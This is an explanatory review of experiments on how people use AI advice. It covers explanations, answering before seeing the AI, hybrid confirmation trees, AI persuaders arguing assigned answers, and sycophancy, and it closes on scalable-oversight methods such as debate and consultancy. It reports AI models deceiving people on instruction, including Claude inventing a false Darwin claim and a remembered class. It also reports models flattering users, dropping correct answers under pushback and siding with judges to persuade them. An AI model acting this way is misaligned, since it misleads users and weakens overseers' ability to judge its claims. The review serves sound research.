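In principle, an explanation should help people see when the advice is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people, who predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three of the four groups also saw a written explanation, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

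Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy did not change significantly. The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, but they did not find this effect. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made it harder for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

These results don't rule out that explanations sometimes help. In the experiments pooled by *AutoAnalysis*, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. But those experiments also differed in other ways, whereas Marusich and colleagues varied only the explanation within each task. The kind of task may matter more. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on how chatbots manipulate users, cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if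 checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A proof or the solution to a maze meets this condition, but an account of why a student might fail does not, because it can sound reasonable whether or not the student fails. The card problem, where one person with the right answer could convince a group, differed in the same way from questions where discussion mainly produced agreement.

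An explanation can also lead people to make less use of what they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used a hiring task in which the AI was more accurate than people without special knowledge of the candidates, but less accurate than people who had it. Showing the AI's reasoning increased trust in the AI but led people to use their special knowledge less. This is a particular risk in hidden profiles, where reaching the right answer requires combining information that the human and the AI hold separately.

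### Answering before seeing the AI

If people anchor on the first answer they see, they might resist bad advice better after giving their own answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people from Spain. Each read three criminal cases and rated the probability that the defendant was guilty as low, medium or high. In each case, the seven witness statements all pointed toward guilt or all pointed toward innocence. A fictitious AI gave the correct rating in the first two cases and the opposite rating in the third.

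One group judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the other judged it afterwards. Seeing the rating first moved people toward the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who had not yet seen its rating judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of those who had seen its ratings judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not.

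The 66.2% figure measures judgments that people made before any advice, so it isn't evidence that answering first protects the final decision. When these participants then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the correct answer. In the group that saw the AI's rating first, 34.2% were correct at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's rating, while 67 chose "medium", apparently as a compromise between the witnesses and the AI.

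A second experiment with 260 people used clearer evidence and a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, participants who had seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 for those who had not.

Other experiments give more support to answering before seeing the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen, in which people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made their own prediction and then revised it after seeing an algorithm's. Everett and colleagues also varied the order in their trial with clinicians.

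Answering first is one of several designs that make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them in an experiment with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it.

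People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so those designs are hard to introduce where users can choose their tools. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* cites a later experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three designs of this kind failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on those judgments.

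A design that reduces overreliance may still leave accuracy unchanged. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In two experiments, participants could ask for the AI's verdict or for a score of how similar the faces were. In the third, they answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their answer.

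None of these designs changed overall accuracy significantly compared with showing the advice immediately. People were less likely to follow advice that contradicted an answer they had already given, whether the advice was right or wrong. They also followed the AI less when they had asked for a similarity score and more when they had asked for a plain verdict.

People have little to gain from resisting an AI this accurate. Of every 1,000 pairs, it gets 925 right and 75 wrong. A design that makes people reject wrong advice 12 percentage points more often saves 9 answers, but it loses about as many if it also makes them reject right advice 1 point more often. Such a design can improve accuracy only if it makes people more selective, not just more sceptical. With a less accurate AI, general scepticism does less harm and can help, as it did in the experiment by Ma and colleagues.

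### Keeping the two judgments apart

A person's first answer may be more useful as an input to a rule that combines answers than to the person who gave it. In the trial by Agudo and colleagues, participants judged the misleading case best before they saw the AI. Kokje and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Phillips and others in which combining the judgments of one trained face examiner and one algorithm gave perfect accuracy.

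The hybrid confirmation tree is a simple rule of this kind. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with ordinary AI advice using 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgments. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again.

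The researchers simulated the tree by taking answers people had given without AI and trying every possible pairing of a first person with a second. The tree was more accurate than advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

When a person and the AI disagree, the tree's independent tiebreaker corrects more of the person's wrong answers than advice does, but preserves fewer of the right ones. In disagreements where the AI was right, people who received its advice adopted it 34% of the time, while the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, people who received its advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. The table applies these rates to 100 average cases.

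| First answers | Cases | Right after advice | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| Only the person right | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73.5 | 77.0 |

The difference between the totals is slightly less than 4.45 because the table multiplies rounded averages. The first person is right in 69 of the 100 cases. Advice has a correction rate of 23% and a loss rate of 4%, compared with 48% and 10% for the tree. The tree does better because the AI is right in most disagreements.

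The AI alone is right in 77 of the 100 cases, so on average the tree only matches it. The tree produces more augmentation than advice does, but no synergy. In datasets where people given advice were less accurate than the AI alone, the tree came closer to the AI's accuracy, and where they were already more accurate than the AI, the tree was more accurate still.

### When the tree beats the AI alone

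A short derivation shows when to expect synergy. Let p be the accuracy of each person and q the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability pq.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability p(1 − q)p.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability (1 − p)qp.

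Adding these gives

accuracy of the tree = p² + 2pq(1 − p)

This is the accuracy of a majority vote among two people and an AI, because a third vote matters only when the first two differ. The tree gets the same result with less work and is more accurate than a single person whenever q is above one half.

To beat the AI alone, the tree needs p² + 2pq(1 − p) > q. Since 1 − 2p(1 − p) equals p² + (1 − p)², this rearranges to p²(1 − q) > q(1 − p)², or

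q/(1 − q) < (p/(1 − p))²

The left side is the odds that the AI is right, and the right side is the odds that two people who independently agree are right. The tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it, so it improves on the AI only if two agreeing people are more reliable than the AI.

If people are right 70% of the time, their odds of being right are 7 to 3. Squaring those odds gives 49 to 9, or 84.5%, so the tree beats any AI less accurate than that. If people are right 60% of the time, their squared odds are 9 to 4, and the limit falls to 69.2%. The next table compares the tree with advice, assuming that people adopt right advice and resist wrong advice at the rates Berger and colleagues measured.

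| AI alone | Advice, people 70% accurate | Tree, people 70% accurate | Tree, people 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 64.8% |
| 70% | 72.9% | 78.4% | 69.6% |
| 80% | 75.4% | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| 90% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 79.2% |

The advice column also suggests why the pooled experiments showed gains when people were more accurate than the AI and losses when they were less accurate. For people who are right 70% of the time, advice produces synergy only if the AI's accuracy is between about 58% and 74%, which is from 12 points below theirs to only 4 points above. Above that range, people reject too much of the AI's good advice. Real users probably follow a better AI more readily, which would widen the range, but the 2024 analysis suggests they don't adjust enough.

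The independence assumption makes the tree look more accurate than it is. If errors were independent, the tiebreaker would be right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. In fact, tiebreakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right. Evidently, many cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for people. Anyone using the tree should therefore measure how often tiebreakers correct the AI's errors, and not rely on the formula alone.

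### Objections to the tree

The tree requires a second person whenever the first disagrees with the AI, which happened in 22% of cases in the book review dataset and 49% in the hotel review dataset. Advice uses only one person per case, so the comparison is uneven. With the same staff time, an organisation could instead have a second person review the hardest cases with AI advice, but Berger and colleagues did not test this.

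Who the second person is also matters a great deal. In the five datasets where the same people judged cases with and without advice, the researchers sorted participants into low, middle and high performers. When the first person was a low performer and a high performer broke the ties, the tree was 17 points more accurate than advice. When a low performer broke the ties, it was 1 to 3.3 points less accurate than advice, depending on the first person's ability. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most experienced staff for disagreements, so that a senior doctor would see only the cases on which a junior doctor and the AI differ.

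When the AI was wrong, the tree did about 12 points worse than advice and about 17 points worse than people without AI. It did better overall because the AI was right on 77% of cases. Average accuracy can be a poor guide if the AI's rare errors are especially harmful or if it starts to fail on a new kind of case. However, the tree detected more true positives, such as cancers, than advice did in every dataset, though it correctly cleared more negatives in only half of them.

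The tree also fails when people can barely do the task. Berger and colleagues compared it with 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations. The tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in 2 and worse in 3. The three in which it was worse all involved detecting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. A tiebreaker on this task is right only about half the time, and the formula gives the tree an accuracy of only about 70%. People who received the AI's advice could have matched or beaten the tree by accepting more of that advice, without getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

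The tree's results in these comparisons were calculated from answers people had already given for other purposes. The simulated tiebreakers did not know that anyone had disagreed, whereas a real tiebreaker would know the case was disputed and might look more carefully or try to guess the AI's answer.

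## Experiments in which an AI argues with a person

In the experiments on advice, the AI gave its answer once, sometimes with an explanation. A chatbot can also reply to doubts and come up with new arguments. That gives it more chances to correct a person's mistake, but also to talk the person out of a right answer. Researchers measure both effects by telling an AI to argue for an assigned answer, which is right on some questions and wrong on others.

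### A quiz with truthful and deceptive persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people in the United States for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, some alone and others while chatting with a persuader for two to three minutes per question. The persuader was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans each won a £10 bonus. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

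One item was the true statement that Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage on the Beagle. Claude argued that it was false, telling an unsure participant that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and that people mix up the names because he wrote about beagles. Claude also said it remembered this from a history of science class.

| | Followed the persuader | Answered correctly | Change from working alone |
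|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | – | 70.2% | – |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Paid human, arguing for the right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Paid human, arguing for the wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

The first two columns don't match because about a third of the questions were forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks. Nobody knew the answers yet, so "truthful" persuaders argued that the recent trend would continue and "deceptive" ones argued that it would not. The first column shows how often people sided with the persuader, while the second is based on what happened. The trend continued in 14 of the 18 forecasts.

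Truth looks almost twice as persuasive as falsehood in the first column at least partly because most people would have chosen the right answer anyway. If 60% of quiz takers know an answer and never change it, while the other 40% guess and always follow the persuader, the persuader will succeed 100% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 40% of the time when arguing for the wrong one, even though the guessers follow truth and falsehood equally. Claude's actual figures without the forecasts were 94% and 40%. Working alone, these people would be right 80% of the time, which is also close to the real figure for those questions.

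### How often the AI has to be right

Whether talking to Claude helps depends on the share of its arguments that are truthful, t. A truthful argument adds 12.2 points of accuracy and a deceptive one subtracts 15.1, so talking to Claude breaks even when

12.2t = 15.1(1 − t), which gives t = 15.1/27.3 ≈ 55%

The same calculation with the rates at which people followed Claude gives a gain of 18.4 points, a loss of 15.9 points and a break-even point of 46%. This break-even point is too low because the calculation counts siding with a trend as correct even if the trend did not continue.

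In a follow-up with 559 participants, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. Some of the conspiracies were real, such as the CIA's tests of LSD on unwitting citizens. People were right 75.3% of the time when working alone, 83.6% when DeepSeek was truthful, and 57.8% when it was deceptive. DeepSeek's break-even point is much higher than Claude's.

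| Persuader and questions | Gain when truthful | Loss when deceptive | Break-even share of truthful arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans, all questions | 7.8 | 7.8 | 50% |
| Claude, all questions | 12.2 | 15.1 | 55% |
| Claude, without forecasts | about 14 | about 19 | about 58% |
| Claude, without the 12 easiest questions | 15.3 | 10.9 | 42% |
| DeepSeek, all questions | 8.3 | 17.5 | 68% |

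The break-even point varies so much partly because more accurate people have more to lose, like the expert in the earlier example. If c is the correction rate under truthful arguments and k the loss rate under deceptive ones, people whose accuracy alone is A break even when t(1 − A)c = (1 − t)Ak, or

t/(1 − t) = A/(1 − A) × k/c

If truth and falsehood are equally persuasive, c equals k and the AI has to be right more often than the person to improve their joint accuracy. For Claude, c was about 41% (12.2 of the 29.8 points that people missed alone) and k was about 22% (15.1 of the 70.2 points they got alone). These are net figures, since the quiz did not record people's answers before they talked. The higher value of c also doesn't prove that truth was more persuasive. In the example with the guessers, c would be 100% and k 25%, because nearly everyone with a wrong answer is guessing, while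 many people with a right answer are not.

The quiz figures also suggest that a person and an AI would achieve synergy if the AI is right on between 55% and about 76% of questions, close to the 58% to 74% calculated for advice without discussion. With an AI that is right on a share t of questions, quiz takers would score 55.1 + 27.3t percent. This is better than they do alone if t is above 55%, and better than the AI does alone if t is below about 76%. An AI that is right 90% of the time would bring them to only about 80%. These estimates assume that the AI's errors fall on questions at random and that people would treat a mostly truthful AI as they treated one that was wrong half of the time, although they would probably trust it more.

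Across all their questions, people who talked to Claude were right about 69% of the time, slightly less often than people who worked alone. But they were overconfident, with an average confidence of 78.9%, compared with 66.5% for those who worked alone.

### Whether people learn which AI to trust

Claude's influence declined over the ten questions. On the first question, people followed it about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, and this lead shrank by about a point per question. DeepSeek's lead also shrank, from about 7 points. The decline came mainly when the AI argued for wrong answers. When people had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed it less afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%), a drop that did not occur with human persuaders.

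The quiz did not reveal the right answers until the end, so people could notice when Claude was wrong only from what they already knew. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions that make this harder. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. In a trial run, people were right 47% of the time, about as often as by tossing a coin.

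Participants then discussed five of these questions with an "advisor", OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to defend an assigned answer. That answer was correct in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant on a question the participant felt unsure about.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of them followed an advisor that had always been right, 80% followed one that had been right half of the time, and 61% followed one that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students never learned the right answers, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Without feedback, students followed an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had always been right.

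In the first experiment, participants' average confidence on that question rose from 21% to 76% after the final conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

A third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for a wrong answer. Some students talked with the AI, while others saw only a hint stating its answer. The table shows the share of students who gave up their correct answer.

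| | AI right in the first four rounds | AI wrong in the first four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. With feedback, students learned to resist an AI that had been wrong, but they also became more vulnerable to one that had been right. Averaged over the two kinds of AI, the conversations misled about 44% of students with feedback and 43% without. Relying on a good record made sense, since an advisor that has been right four times will usually be right again, but it makes students less likely to catch the advisor's occasional mistakes.

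People also need to act on what they have noticed. Students in the first experiment rated the always-wrong advisor's reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, but most followed its advice on the last question. They were unsure whether it had made honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

A good record may matter less than people's initial trust in AI. In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisors. When participants disagreed with their advisor in the first conversation, they switched to GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and to a human's 50% of the time. After the advisor had given four right answers in a row, the rates were 90% and 51%, increases that could be due to chance. But if GPT-5 had been wrong in half of the earlier rounds, participants followed it only 55% of the time on the last question.

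### What conversation adds to a bare answer

The AI was always wrong on the last question of the third experiment, where conversations misled 42% of students and hints misled 17%. This result doesn't show how conversations and hints compare when the AI argues for the right answer, as it sometimes did in the earlier rounds. The next table covers the rounds in which students received no feedback and had initially disagreed with the AI.

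| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| Hint | 25% | 32% |

Compared with a hint, conversation raised the correction rate by 56 percentage points and the loss rate by 16. At these rates, conversation produces more right answers than a hint if the AI is right in at least 22% of disagreements. Students who saw only hints did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and they had no arguments to test, unlike students who talked with the AI. This comparison was exploratory, and each student's AI was either right in all four rounds or wrong in all four, so the table compares different groups of students. It is still some of the most direct evidence that discussion can make people better at choosing which AI answers to accept, not just more likely to accept them.

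People were noticeably more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one only when they started out confident. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements with AI advisors across the four experiments and estimated how often people changed their minds at each level of confidence. Among people who were 50% sure, the AI changed about 83% of wrong answers and 82% of right ones. Among people who were 90% sure, it changed about 77% of wrong answers but only 60% of right ones. For unsure people, c and k are nearly equal, so a conversation improves accuracy only if the AI is right more often than they are.

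Confidence offered limited protection, because participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those were wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to mislead, but people who said they knew more about a subject were not.

Human advisors were less persuasive than GPT-5 but may have left people with more accurate answers. On the last question of the fourth experiment, people followed human advisors 65% of the time when the advisor was right and 33% when the advisor was wrong, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. If the advisor argues for the right answer half the time and the person always disagrees at first, these rates leave people right 66% of the time after talking to a human and about 58% after talking to GPT-5. This comparison is tentative because the difference between how often people followed right and wrong advice was not reliably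 larger for human advisors. Human advisors did worst when they had answered the question correctly themselves and then had to argue for a wrong answer. They succeeded only 26% of the time, which suggests that people find it harder to defend a claim they know is false.

Jones's students were much easier to mislead than Liu's quiz takers. In Liu's study, Claude talked people out of roughly a fifth of their right answers. In Jones's third experiment, GPT-4.5 talked students out of more than two fifths of theirs, although the students had been very sure of those answers. The questions probably explain much of the difference. People who remember that Popeye eats spinach can ignore a clever argument, but a plausible calculation may lead them to abandon an intuition about a physics puzzle. Liu and colleagues, unlike Jones and colleagues, also paid people for accuracy. How often an AI misleads people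 therefore depends heavily on what they know and how much they care about being right.

### Persuasiveness and factual accuracy

An AI can also mislead people without instructions to deceive them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in Britain talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far people's agreement shifted on a 100-point scale, and used a language model to check 466,769 of the AIs' factual claims. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

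The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and it also worked better than telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. But it made the most persuasive models less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% under other instructions to 62%.

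Some training also made models more persuasive but less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies that open models sent. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same open models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive.

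The number of claims an AI made seems to have mattered more for persuasion than whether those claims were false. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more movement in people's views. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that makes more claims may run short of true ones. With the most persuasive combination of methods, an AI made an estimated 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% (about seven) were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

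Political opinions have no agreed correct answers, so these experiments cannot measure whether people's views became more or less accurate. They found that an AI's persuasiveness is a poor guide to its reliability, so choosing a chatbot because users find it convincing may mean choosing one that makes more errors.

The same ability can correct errors when the AI argues for the truth. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, including the claim that the moon landings were fake. The result is notable because people often hold such beliefs firmly. But because the AI always argued against false beliefs, the experiment could show it correcting people's errors but not talking them out of true beliefs.

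A convincing AI does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without advice. They rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, differences that could be due to chance. The experiment had 572 participants, some of whom served as advisors, so it could have missed a difference of a few pounds. It also did not measure accuracy, because there is no right amount to donate.

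### When the person changes the AI's answer

The donation experiment may have found no effect because the AI adapted to the people it was advising. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. It endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors.

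An AI that adapts to the user does little harm on matters of preference, but when a question has a right answer, it may give up a correct view that the person needed to hear. Batista and Griffiths summarise two measurements of this from 2025. Fanous and colleagues asked language models medical and mathematical questions and then disagreed with their answers. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases. Wang and colleagues stated a wrong belief along with the question, and models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

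Stating an opinion in the question seems to do more harm than objecting afterwards, though the two studies used different questions and models. A person who wants the AI's independent view is better off asking before they say what they think, just as two people do better if they write down their estimates before they talk.

Models can keep defending an answer when instructed to. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models arguing for a right answer conceded in only 1 of 1,467 conversations, while models arguing for a wrong answer conceded in 8%. Nearly half of all concessions came on a single puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, where the wrong answer was especially hard to defend. GPT-5, the newer of the two models, never conceded in 702 conversations, whether it was right or wrong. An AI that never concedes won't be talked out of a right answer, but the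 person can't correct its wrong ones either. For each to be able to correct the other, the AI has to yield to good arguments and not to mere disagreement.

### How sycophantic chatbots change accuracy and confidence

A small experiment shows how a chatbot can prolong a person's mistake by agreeing with it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs, each with four planted errors, using a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots received the same notes on what the student had misunderstood. One corrected the misunderstandings, while the other went along with them.

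Students using the agreeable chatbot corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time following unhelpful suggestions and ended up with worse programs. But they rated both chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. Bo and colleagues had built the chatbots to differ as much as possible when a student was wrong, so the experiment shows that sycophancy can cause harm but doesn't measure how much an ordinary chatbot causes.

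The number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths included ordinary chatbot behaviour as one of its conditions. Its 557 participants saw the sequence 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the rule. If someone guessed "numbers that increase by two", a confirming chatbot might offer 8, 10, 12. This sequence fits both the guess and the true rule, so the person could not tell from it that the guess was wrong. They could have told from 2, 8, 14, which fits only the true rule.

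| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The chatbot without special instructions had almost the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. In the group whose chatbot had instructions to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, 11.8% found the rule. The choice of evidence therefore seems to matter more than a flattering tone. More people dropped out of the group that saw random examples, which may have inflated its success rate. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show that an ordinary chatbot makes people less accurate than working alone.

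Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included such a group. They gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, ranging from estimating a tax bill to dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. On some tasks they then decided straight away, and on others they talked for a few minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 before deciding.

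The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the option the person already leaned toward. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further in that direction. Instead, people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to it. On tasks with a right answer, their accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a participant from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. Their confidence rose by a similar amount (0.14 standard deviations).

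The chatbots here supplied a different kind of information from those in the number-rule experiment, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. If 62% of the considerations support a person's view, 38% oppose it, and some of those may be new to the person. Participants could also learn how to do a calculation, whichever way they had been leaning. In the number-rule experiment, the only new information was the next sequence, and a sequence chosen to fit the person's guess told them almost nothing. A biased source can still be better than none if it sometimes mentions what the person has missed.

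Sycophancy still reduced the benefit. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to make people feel confident about their first leaning. It pulled people away from that leaning less than the ordinary chatbot did, though it did not make their choices more extreme than if they had decided alone. People found this version less useful and less enjoyable, so they seem to notice heavy flattery, though they may like milder flattery. Batista and Griffiths describe a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, although brief conversations with a sycophantic AI had made their attitudes more extreme and more certain.

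## Experiments in which people judge the claims of a more capable AI

In the quiz experiments, people could sometimes resist an AI's false arguments because they already knew the answer. People who check the work of a more knowledgeable AI rarely know the answer beforehand. Researchers who study "scalable oversight" look for procedures that let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger system.

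A common way to test such procedures, called sandwiching, uses an AI whose ability lies between a non-expert's and an expert's. The non-expert works with the AI, and researchers check the pair's answer against the expert's. Some researchers create the knowledge gap by letting the AI read a text that the non-expert cannot see. Others choose subjects that few people know, such as surgery or contract law.

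### Consultancy, debate and open consultancy

In consultancy, researchers assign the AI one of two answers and tell it to persuade the judge. The judge questions the AI, typically over three rounds, and then decides. The assigned answer is right half of the time, so a judge who always believed the AI would be right 50% of the time.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers before a judge. It rests on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose an AI claims that a contract is void because a deadline has passed. A judge who knows no contract law might accept this, but an opposing AI could point to a clause that extends the deadline, and the judge would then have to check only that clause.

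The order in which debaters speak can bias the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that when debaters took turns, the AI judge favoured the second speaker, who could respond to the first without facing a reply in that round. Many experiments therefore have both debaters write at the same time and show the arguments in both orders.

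In open consultancy, a single AI chooses which answer to defend. It usually picks the one it would give if asked directly, so a judge who always accepted its answer would be about as accurate as the AI. But an AI that is trying to persuade might choose whichever answer the judge is more likely to accept. In the same 2025 experiments, four language models read a description of a judge who disagreed with them, then chose a side to defend on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. They tended to choose the judge's side over their own. Those questions had no right answers, so the experiments didn't measure how much this tendency would reduce accuracy.

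### Early experiments

Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people chat with a language model about difficult questions that tested factual knowledge and reading comprehension. People working with the model did better than both the model alone and people working without it, an outcome called synergy.

Michael and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about a text they could not see, after either a debate or a consultancy. The judges were more accurate after debates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in consultancies with human consultants to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

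Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the experts, again with a text hidden from the judges. When a single consultant argued unopposed, judges agreed more often with more persuasive consultants. This made the judges less accurate, because the consultants were wrong half of the time. When two equally persuasive models debated each other, making both more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy.

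The synergy in Bowman's experiment may have a simpler explanation than good judgment. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that longer ones went with fewer correct answers on factual questions. People who answered correctly took an average of 4.5 turns, and people who answered incorrectly took 5.6. In a second data set from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Conversation length made no difference on reading comprehension.

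This correlation doesn't show that the extra turns caused the errors. People probably asked more when a question was hard or the AI's first reply looked doubtful, and they would have got more of those questions wrong however long they talked. But the pattern also fits a simple strategy Recchia and colleagues describe, in which people answer a question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise copy the AI.

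This strategy can produce synergy even if nobody detects a mistake in the AI's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of about 65. The AI gets 70 right, including 21 of the 30 that the person knows. If the person answers those 30 and copies the AI on the others, they score 30 + 49 = 79. If the AI's 70 right answers instead included all 30 that the person knows, the same strategy would score 30 + 40 = 70, no better than the AI alone. The synergy depends on the person knowing things that the AI does not, so it shrinks as AI systems learn more.

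### Questioning an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues designed their first study so that participants would know little about the questions. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. GPT-3.5 got exactly three of each person's four questions right when asked directly. The instructions suggested ways to cross-examine it, such as resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether it contradicted itself.

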